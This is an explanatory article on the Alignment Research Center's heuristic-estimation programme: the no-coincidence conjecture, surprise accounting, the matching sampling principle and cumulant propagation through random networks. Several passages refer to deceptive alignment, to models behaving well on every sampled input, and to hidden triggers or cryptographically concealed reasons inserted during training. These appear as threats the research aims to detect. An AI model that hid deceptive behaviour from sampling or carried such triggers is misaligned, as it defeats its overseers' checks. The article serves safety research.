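- If each worker draws a job independently, all three can do their jobs with probability 1 × 2/3 × 1/3. Multiplying by 6 gives 1.33.
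- If each job independently draws a worker, the calculation is the same and also gives 1.33.
- If we draw three worker–job pairs from the whole matrix, each is suitable with probability 6/9. The estimate is 6 × (6/9)³ = 1.78.

There is a natural way to combine them. We start with 1.78, correct it for the fact that the workers must all be different, and then correct it for the fact that the jobs must all be different:

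1.78 × (1.33/1.78) × (1.33/1.78) = 1

This happens to be exactly right. It assumes the two corrections are independent, and its answer is never negative for a matrix with no negative entries.

For 3 × 3 matrices of random Gaussian numbers, regression gives a different rule, which multiplies the sum of the first two estimates by 0.87 and subtracts 0.30 times the third. In our example, this gives about 1.8. If only one worker can do any job, and that worker can do only one, the rule gives about −0.002, but the number of assignments can't be negative.

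The weights depend on which matrices we average over. Using Gaussian matrices arguably put regression at a disadvantage here, because they contain negative numbers and a table of workers and jobs doesn't. Christiano and colleagues consider the arbitrariness of this choice perhaps the greatest weakness of accuracy. An estimator's assessment of a matrix should depend on that matrix and the arguments supplied, not on which other matrices it might have been given.

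They rejected accuracy for this reason, because of the computational barrier, and because it rules out the natural way to combine estimates of a permanent. They still think a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but have no satisfactory formal version of this principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* explains that ARC had by then turned mostly to modelling the distribution of a network's activations. In this approach, an explanation is a description of that distribution.

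### Other ways to handle unproved claims

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. It combines the predictions of many algorithms, giving more weight to those that have done well so far, and updates the weights as proofs arrive. It could assign a probability to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7, for example, long before anyone calculated that digit.

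Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, notes that ARC's goal may remind readers of logical induction but is different. A logical inductor could eventually learn to rely on arguments like the twin-prime estimate if they kept making good predictions, but it wouldn't automatically change its probability the first time someone presented such an argument. ARC wants an estimator that can assess the argument directly, without needing a track record.

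Another approach is to choose the probability distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond the known facts. This makes several quantities independent if we know only their separate distributions, and jointly Gaussian if we know only their means and covariances. It also fixes the earlier example, where the estimate of a square was negative, by setting the missing covariance of X and Z to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42.

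With higher cumulants, though, there may be no distribution with maximum entropy. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant 100. We can take a nearly Gaussian distribution and add a very rare, very large value that supplies the fourth cumulant. As we make this value rarer and larger, the entropy rises towards that of a Gaussian but never reaches it, while the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to compute its predictions in a reasonable time.

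A third option is to prove ordinary theorems about random models, which doesn't require a new kind of logic. In 1936 Harald Cramér replaced the primes with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. We can prove that, with probability 1, this set contains infinitely many twin pairs (numbers that differ by 2). But the same proof works for numbers that differ by 1, and the only such pair of real primes is 2 and 3. The uncertain step is therefore applying a theorem about the random set to the real primes.

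We could improve the model by requiring the random set to share some proven properties of the primes. But if we can choose any properties we like, we can reach almost any conclusion, so someone still has to judge which choices are fair. This objection is weaker for a neural network whose weights were actually drawn at random, because the random model then describes how the network was made.

### Vaintrob's objection and retraction

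Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left unconvinced by its basic idea. He thought that logic and statistics were separate subjects and that examples like the twin primes only made them look connected. Simple distributions are common in mathematics, as they are in nature, but that doesn't imply that one formal language can cover both proofs and statistical estimates. He compared this to DNA, which chemists and information theorists both study without having a combined theory of the two fields.

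Vaintrob later withdrew this blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He changed his mind because of the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that very striking properties always have a structural reason. A complete explanation of why a circuit has such a property may have to combine a theorem with a statistical estimate. For example, one part of the circuit may always output 0 because of a theorem, while another behaves like a random function with 100 output bits, which produces all zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

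He still considers the twin primes a largely misleading introduction to the subject, especially for mathematicians. The example illustrates the definition well, since the corrections in the twin-prime table combine proofs with presumptions of independence. But mathematicians already knew to look at remainders after division by small primes, and nobody has an equivalent list of what to look at in a neural network.

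Vaintrob also sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, logic with heuristic arguments can't be more than ordinary logic with extra axioms. He doesn't think this makes the research pointless. Equations in whole numbers can also encode any logical statement, and mathematicians still have useful special methods for solving them.

Vaintrob's other doubts are more practical. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour from anyone without the key. He expects heuristic arguments to be of little use against deception hidden in this way. He also thought ARC's results were not yet strong enough to show the field was productive, and he advised its researchers to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems with explicit assumptions.

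## The principle that striking regularities have reasons

A heuristic estimator can correct a bad estimate only if someone gives it an argument, such as the fact that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. If an estimate could be badly wrong for no reason that anyone could state, the estimator would have no way to correct it. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that heuristic arguments often fail, but claims that when one does, there is a more sophisticated argument that explains the failure. This is the no-coincidence principle, which changed Vaintrob's mind about ARC's programme.

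### Why mathematicians believe what they cannot prove

The principle comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are so confident of some unproved statements. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) discusses, among other examples, the belief that π is normal. This means that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that every digit beyond some point is 0 or 1.

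Gowers argues that a bias in the digits would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. Computers have calculated more than 60 trillion digits, and no bias has appeared. His first step applies the general principle that no "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens without a reason.

On this view, when mathematicians call a statement "almost certainly true", they are judging how likely there is to be a reason against it. They can base that judgment on how often similar statements have turned out to have surprising reasons behind them. Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the primes are spread, at least a 90% chance of being true.

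The principle doesn't imply that patterns continue. For example, e^(π√163) is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is not whole, although the twelve nines after its decimal point make it reasonable to guess that it is. The nines have a reason. Number theory gives a series for e^(π√163) that begins with the whole number 640,320³ + 744, and the remaining terms are all tiny but don't sum to zero. This explains both why the nines appear and why they stop.

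A reason also doesn't have to be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to be slightly ahead of those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, but the known proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Physicists have a similar rule, naturalness, but mathematicians have far more cases to test their rule on.

### A version for circuits

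The words "outrageous" and "reason" are too vague for anyone to prove or refute the principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore formulated a precise version in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length and never gives two inputs the same output. Neyman suggests building a random reversible circuit on 3n bits from n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the bits into groups of three and applies to each group one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits, chosen at random.

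We can call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If we presume that the outputs are independent, the chance that a circuit is zero-avoiding is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, about a million of the trillion relevant outputs should end in 20 zeros, and the chance that none do is about 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so luck alone shouldn't produce even one circuit with no such output.

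Some circuits are zero-avoiding anyway. The simplest flips every bit. In others, one of the last 20 input bits travels through the whole circuit and comes out flipped among the last 20 output bits, so a 0 becomes a 1. A random gate passes on a given bit, flipped or not, with probability 3/35, and this has to happen in all 400 layers. The chance is roughly 10^(−426), which is far greater than 10^(−455,000). The default estimate is wrong about these circuits for a reason that we can state by listing the wires the bit travels along.

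The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that something similar holds for every zero-avoiding circuit. It states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π (unrelated to the number π), such that:

- For every zero-avoiding C, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

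### What the conditions require

V is a single algorithm that has to work for circuits of every size. "Polynomial" means that its running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so V can't try all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs.

The first condition allows no exceptions, so it covers even circuits designed to be confusing. But it requires only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it quickly. The second condition stops V from accepting everything, because it requires V to reject nearly all random circuits, whatever the advice.

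V may still accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. Neyman gives the example of circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. On average, one of the 2ⁿ relevant combinations of the other bits gives an output ending in n zeros, so about 1/e of these circuits, or 37%, are zero-avoiding. V may have no quick way to distinguish them from the others, so it should accept them all when given the advice that the first n bits never change.

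This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than the claim that every true statement of this kind has a short proof. If V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that every logic puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC.

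We can turn any logic puzzle into a reversible circuit by splitting the input into three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z unless x solves the puzzle. If x is a solution and z is all zeros, the output still ends in n zeros. The circuit is therefore zero-avoiding exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so proving that it is zero-avoiding requires proving that no solution exists. V can accept every circuit of this form without settling that question, because random circuits almost never leave x and y unchanged.

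V's acceptance therefore means only that the default estimate can't be trusted for this circuit. A safety audit would also need a better estimate.

### Measuring surprise in bits

The conjecture is about whether explanations exist. To measure how good an explanation is, Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds up two kinds of improbability:

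total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. The first term counts the features of the explanation that could easily have been different.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin toss, this result has a surprise of 256 bits.

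We can first point out that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

We can then compare the NOT gates on the 15 pairs of matching wires in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 more bits to describe, and it implies that the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78%.

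Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits. The swap makes the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
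| Also the swapped AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the last step depends on it. Listing all 256 outputs would take 256 bits and leave nothing unexplained, so a bare list is no better than no explanation. There is also no reason to expect a total below 23 bits, because ARC chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its opposite, which determined exactly these 23 features.

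The bit counts depend on what we assume about a typical circuit. The final OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely, and ARC has no general rule for choosing such assumptions.

A zero-avoiding circuit with n = 20 has a surprise of about 1.5 million bits under the default estimate. Specifying all its gates and wires takes fewer than 235,000 bits, so even picking the luckiest circuit couldn't account for that much surprise.

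### Things that are true for no reason

Readers of *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that many mathematical facts are true for no further reason. For example, a simple program may run for 15,000 steps without stopping, and there may be no shorter explanation than the run itself. Jacob Hilton replied that whether to expect a reason depends on how many possibilities there are. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that has a 1% chance of being true, then about ten of the 1,024 such possibilities will be true by luck, and we shouldn't expect reasons for those. The principle applies only to coincidences so rare that we wouldn't expect to find even one among all the possibilities.

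A harder objection comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved, and some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Vaintrob concludes in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that some reasons will always remain mysterious, and that the most ambitious versions of the principle are as hopeless as David Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics consistent.

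Incompleteness is a problem only for infinite families of circuits, since trying every input would settle whether a single circuit is zero-avoiding. Suppose the nth puzzle is to find a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics that takes at most n symbols to derive. If the axioms are consistent, all the circuits built from these puzzles are zero-avoiding, but the axioms can't prove that this holds for every n.

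These circuits don't refute the conjecture, because V can still accept them based on their unusual form. The objection is stronger against an estimator that must give the right answer for every circuit. One reader argued that any formal system of heuristic arguments will have blind spots, as proof systems do, and ARC has no general answer to this.

Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms. A proof would have to rule out the implausible possibility that some circuit is zero-avoiding by chance. He still thinks researchers could find a specific V that very likely works.

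### Reasons hidden behind a key

Encryption may be a more practical problem for ARC than incompleteness. With homomorphic encryption, a program can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Its outputs can then have a striking property for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without the secret key.

Someone could also scramble the program itself. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to scramble reversible circuits by making many small random changes that don't affect what the circuit computes. Their construction depends on an unproved assumption about random reversible circuits. If it works, we could scramble the circuit that flips every bit until its gates look random, and it would still be zero-avoiding.

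Such a circuit wouldn't refute the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original circuit and a record of every change, and V could replay the changes to check that they lead to the scrambled version. Whoever scrambled the circuit knows this explanation. But ARC also needs to find explanations, and its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named finding them as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

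ARC proposes in reply to build the explanation alongside the network during training. Default estimates should work well for the random weights at the start. If an algorithm then records each piece of structure as it forms, it never has to recover that structure from the finished weights. ARC would adjust the explanation to keep the total surprise low, so that it also covers any hidden trigger that training adds.

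This requires access to the whole training run, so it wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished model. It also isn't clear that an algorithm could keep up with training. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the algorithm would have limited computing power and would need to decide which parts of the network to use it on. He considers this extremely hard and says nobody knows how to do it. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

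### Attempts to settle the conjecture

The conjecture is still open. ARC proved a similar statement about triangles in random graphs, where a graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by lines. Take three groups of 10,000 points, and join each pair of points from different groups with probability 1/100. The expected number of triangles is about a million, so ten million would be thousands of standard deviations too many. ARC showed that when a large graph has far too many triangles, there is always a short piece of advice that lets a checker detect this in less time than counting them would take. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC decided that these settings were too simple to be a serious test and moved on to circuits.

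Neyman reports that ARC also generated small zero-avoiding circuits at random, and that it was obvious from looking at them why they avoided zeros. This fits the earlier calculation, in which passing one bit through the circuit was a far more likely explanation than pure luck. However, the conjecture covers every zero-avoiding circuit, including very rare ones that a random search would miss.

Glauber De Bona showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, under an extra assumption, the 99% in the conjecture can be raised as close to 100% as we like. Suppose V wrongly accepts 1% of the random circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. De Bona translates each circuit into a second one that fails to be zero-avoiding exactly when V wrongly accepts the first. If the first circuit is zero-avoiding, accepting it isn't a mistake, so the second is zero-avoiding too and V can accept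 both. A stricter checker can therefore require V to accept both circuits, which removes some of the mistakes. If each round removes half of them, seven rounds reduce 1% to less than 0.01%.

The extra assumption is that each round removes at least a fixed share of the mistakes. De Bona finds this plausible but hasn't proved it. The length of the advice and the running time may also grow very quickly with each round, so the result doesn't show that the conjecture implies NP = coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists agree. Refuting it would be very hard, though. If NP equalled coNP, V could check proofs and the conjecture would hold, so a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ. That would also prove P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem.

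ARC cares more about neural networks than about reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a wide random network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. In their approximation, the nonlinear function applied at each neuron must average zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU does not meet this condition because its average is about 0.4. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, a ReLU network raises it to 0.61 after one layer, 0.68 after two, and closer to 1 with each further layer. If we subtract the average from ReLU, the correlation falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually vanishes. Tanh also meets the condition.

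Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The property meant to be outrageous is that no input makes every output negative, but as stated it isn't rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none, and V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. The property would be as outrageous as intended if the networks had only half as many outputs.

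Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They say that if ARC's original conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate V, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure inside a model. If the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models too.

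## Predicting a random network's average output without running it

If the no-coincidence principle is true, every sufficiently striking regularity in a network has an explanation. But it doesn't specify how accurate an estimate based on that explanation should be. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on the standard that an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that this is always possible and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Its researchers have met the standard mainly for networks with random weights, which every network has before training.

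### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a neural network or other program with parameters θ, and let x be its random input. To estimate M's average output by sampling, we choose a tolerance ε and run M on 1/ε² random inputs. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output.

In its first form, the principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of θ has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ. Given θ, π and any ε, G must meet three conditions:

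- It takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of M.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from M's structure.

This version has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so π could simply contain it, and G could copy it out. ARC closes the loophole by giving M a second input c, called the context. G now has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error condition becomes

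E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, far too many to list in π, so the explanation has to describe structure that helps estimate many of them. The condition applies only on average over c, because a particular c could contain a complicated program that π doesn't mention.

An example shows why ARC expects such estimators to exist. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the cause is that several gates share an input, π can include this fact, and G can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

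Alternatively, the output may depend on only the first 10 bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations may give a 1 for no deeper reason. In this case π is the argument that only 10 bits matter, and G spends part of its time checking all 1,024 combinations, which gives the exact answer with about a tenth of the computation that sampling needs.

If G has time for only 512 checks, it can check half the combinations and assume that the rest average 0.5. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling. This improvement is modest, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes for a much larger advantage in trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

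The principle requires only that a suitable π exist. A more practical version requires an algorithm that builds π alongside training, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. G doesn't have to verify that π is true, which ARC accepts because the practical version already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training.

Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, given a record of how the parameters were chosen. They call the conjecture bold. If it is true, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

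### What "mechanistic" means

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center explains the third condition with a problem about prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The problem is to find the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

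Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers at random, and 520 have an even number of prime factors while 480 have an odd number. The checked values add up to 40. Sampling and mechanistic estimation both start from this sum, but they divide it by different numbers:

sampling: 40/1,000 = 0.04

mechanistic: 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The sampler assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator assumes that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. It therefore counts each unchecked value as zero in the sum, and checking a number replaces only that number's zero with the actual value.

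Here the mechanistic estimate is much better, because the true average is within 0.0001 of zero. But if 60% of the numbers had an even count, the true average would be 0.2. Sampling 1,000 numbers would reveal this, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone supplied a reason for the imbalance. ARC claims that such a reason would exist.

Mechanistic methods can use random numbers, as this one does to choose what to check, but they can't rely on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour. Winer applies this rule to a network's internal parts too. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't use that as evidence that they are correlated on other inputs.

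The rule is meant to help with deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model might behave well on every sample. Analysing one neuron at a time wouldn't solve this, because deception would depend on how the neurons work together. Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are simple and independent, so that they can't combine to produce something dangerous.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer admits that his readers won't fully grasp the concept. ARC says that its researchers agree well enough about particular cases for the idea to guide their work, but without a formal definition, the principle as a whole can't yet be proved or refuted.

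### Multiplying one factor at a time

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried to match sampling on problems involving products of many random factors. Its method, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, alternates between a deduction step, which carries out the next part of the calculation exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result so that it doesn't grow too complicated. ARC calls such methods deduction–projection estimators.

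One of these problems is to find the probability that a random point x in n dimensions lies in several random half-spaces at once. Each half-space is the positive side of a plane through the origin, perpendicular to a random direction vᵢ. Each pattern that a perceptron has to memorize divides its possible weights in the same way.

Each direction v has a function h that equals 1 on its positive side and 0 on the other. If x is Gaussian, the best straight-line approximation to h is

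h(x) ≈ 1/2 + 0.399 v·x

Take three directions, each at 60 degrees to the other two, so that each pair has a dot product of 0.5. We start with the approximation for v₁ and multiply it by the exact function for v₂. The average of the product is

1/4 + 0.399² × 0.5 ≈ 0.330

The true value is 1/3. For the projection step, we replace the product with its own best straight-line approximation, 0.330 + 0.199 (v₁ + v₂)·x. Multiplying this by the exact function for v₃ gives an average of

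0.330/2 + 0.199 × 0.399 × (0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.244

The true answer is 0.25, while treating the three conditions as independent gives 0.125. So this simple estimator removes about 95% of the error.

With a larger computing budget, ARC uses polynomials of higher degree. The degree d is the largest for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so with n = 100 dimensions and a budget of 1/ε² = 1,000,000 runs, the degree is 3. ARC writes the polynomials in a different form to find the best one fast enough, because a simple method would take too long.

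The same approach can estimate how many solutions a random logical formula has. For example, each rule in the formula might forbid one of the eight possible combinations of values for three true-or-false variables. A random assignment satisfies two rules with no variables in common with probability (7/8)², or about 0.766. If the rules share one variable, the probability rises to 0.781 when both forbidden combinations give that variable the same value, and falls to 0.75 when they give it opposite values. With thousands of rules, the estimator can't track every such overlap, so it can account for only some of them.

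The projection step keeps the features of the product so far that are most likely to affect the final answer and drops the rest. ARC can calculate which features these are because the remaining factors, though random, have a known distribution.

For half-spaces and random formulas, the Alignment Research Center matches or beats sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors in the amount of computation. It is further behind on permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones, which count the ways to assign workers to jobs. The problem becomes trivial if the entries are +1 or −1 instead, because the terms in the permanent are then uncorrelated with one another, as Winer assumes the values of λ are.

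None of these problems requires an explanation π, because a random instance has no special structure to point out. The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. The later cases would be the networks that successive training steps produce.

### Carrying cumulants through a network

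ARC uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of a random multilayer perceptron without running it on any particular input. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, until it reaches the average output.

The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix is straightforward. If a neuron adds up inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ, and another adds them up with weights uⱼ, then

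mean = Σ wᵢ E[xᵢ]

covariance = Σ wᵢuⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one weight for each quantity involved. This step adds no error.

The difficult step is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the sum Z entering a neuron is a standard Gaussian. Then

E[ReLU(Z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of Z² is 1, and ReLU keeps half of it, so the average of ReLU(Z)² is 1/2. The variance is therefore

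1/2 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341

If the sums entering two neurons have correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is given by a series:

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

This comes from writing ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian. For ρ = 0.5, the terms are 0.125, 0.0199 and 0.0004, which add up to a covariance of about 0.145.

To see how much accuracy we lose by assuming the two neurons are independent, suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean zero. If we treat it as Gaussian, its average after ReLU is 0.399 times its standard deviation.

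| Method | Variance of the difference | Average after the next ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Include the covariance | 0.391 | 0.249 |
| Exact calculation | 0.391 | 0.199 |

Assuming independence makes the answer 65% too high. Including the covariance reduces the error to 25%. The remaining error arises because the difference isn't Gaussian. It is exactly zero a third of the time, when both sums are negative. Third and higher cumulants describe this departure. The error is unusually large here because the last neuron combines only two inputs. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs, and the result is much closer to Gaussian.

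The full algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest. This is a closure, like the one that produced negative energies in turbulence, but in a wide random network the dropped cumulants are small. Wu and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

This result requires two adjustments. First, the algorithm separately handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as a neuron's variance. Two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, so the later terms of the series above quickly become negligible as the network gets wider. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so stopping the series after two terms gives a variance of 0.330 instead of 0.341, and a wider network doesn't reduce this error.

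The second adjustment, used when K is odd, is to also track one number that summarizes the next order. For example, if the algorithm otherwise tracks only means, it also tracks the sum of all the variances. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

The other obstacle is the number of cumulants. At width 256, the table of covariances has 65,536 entries and the table of third cumulants has almost 17 million. The fastest versions of the algorithm compress the third cumulants, without changing the answer, into a form whose size grows only like n².

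The basic idea is much older than these results. Frey and Hinton gave formulas for passing a mean and variance through a ReLU in 1999, and Christiano and colleagues described cumulant propagation in their 2022 paper on heuristic estimators. ARC found the adjustments only after it set out to beat sampling.

### Fewer operations than sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n, their algorithm can reach a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function instead of ReLU, and a target squared error no larger than about 1/n². They expect the proof to extend to ReLU and other common activation functions.

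Cumulant propagation uses the weights of a single network to estimate that network's average output over random inputs, whereas the theory of infinitely wide networks averages over random weights. Wu and colleagues averaged over networks only afterwards, to measure the error.

Large constant factors could make a factor-of-n saving useless in practice, so they also tested ReLU networks of width 256. They ran about 17 billion samples through each of five random networks to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations.

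The algorithm's advantage over sampling depends heavily on depth. It was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If the error grows as fast as this bound allows, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width makes the squared error 512 times as large when K is 3. The ratio L/n also controls how far a random network departs from a Gaussian.

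The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether a neuron's value exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many operations would almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, but the algorithm estimated such probabilities with a relative error of under 30%. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling could detect.

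Low probability estimation requires this kind of estimate, though the event here was just a large output from a random network that nobody had trained to hide anything.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. Ordinary training measures a network's error on sampled inputs and changes the weights to reduce it. Mechanistic training changes the weights to reduce the estimated average error instead. The estimate varies smoothly with the weights, so an algorithm can calculate which changes would lower it. In principle, a network trained this way could learn to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training.

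The idea was tested by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Mechanistic training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates are only guaranteed to be good for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

The algorithm is also often slower than sampling in seconds. Nearly all of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computers do very quickly, but the small remainder takes up most of the running time. ARC made no serious attempt to optimize this and thinks better code would fix it. The problem with depth is more fundamental, because even for random networks, ARC doesn't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width. The same is true of narrow networks when the required error is very small.

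Recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, may be harder still. They can in principle do any computation, so interesting structure can appear in them even by chance. ARC thinks solving this case could be major progress towards the whole principle.

### A contest against sampling

In June 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, invited others to improve on these algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a warm-up problem that uses the same kind of random network, with eight hidden layers of width 256. Contestants had to submit a program that takes the weights and predicts the average output of each neuron in the final layer.

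AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged contestants to use language models. It limited the number of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage. A program's score was its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the operation limit it used. This fraction had a minimum value so that inaccurate programs couldn't win by using very few operations.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* raised the number of layers from 8 to 32 for the first full round and offered $50,000 in prizes. The compute budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times, and cumulant methods lost at 32 layers.

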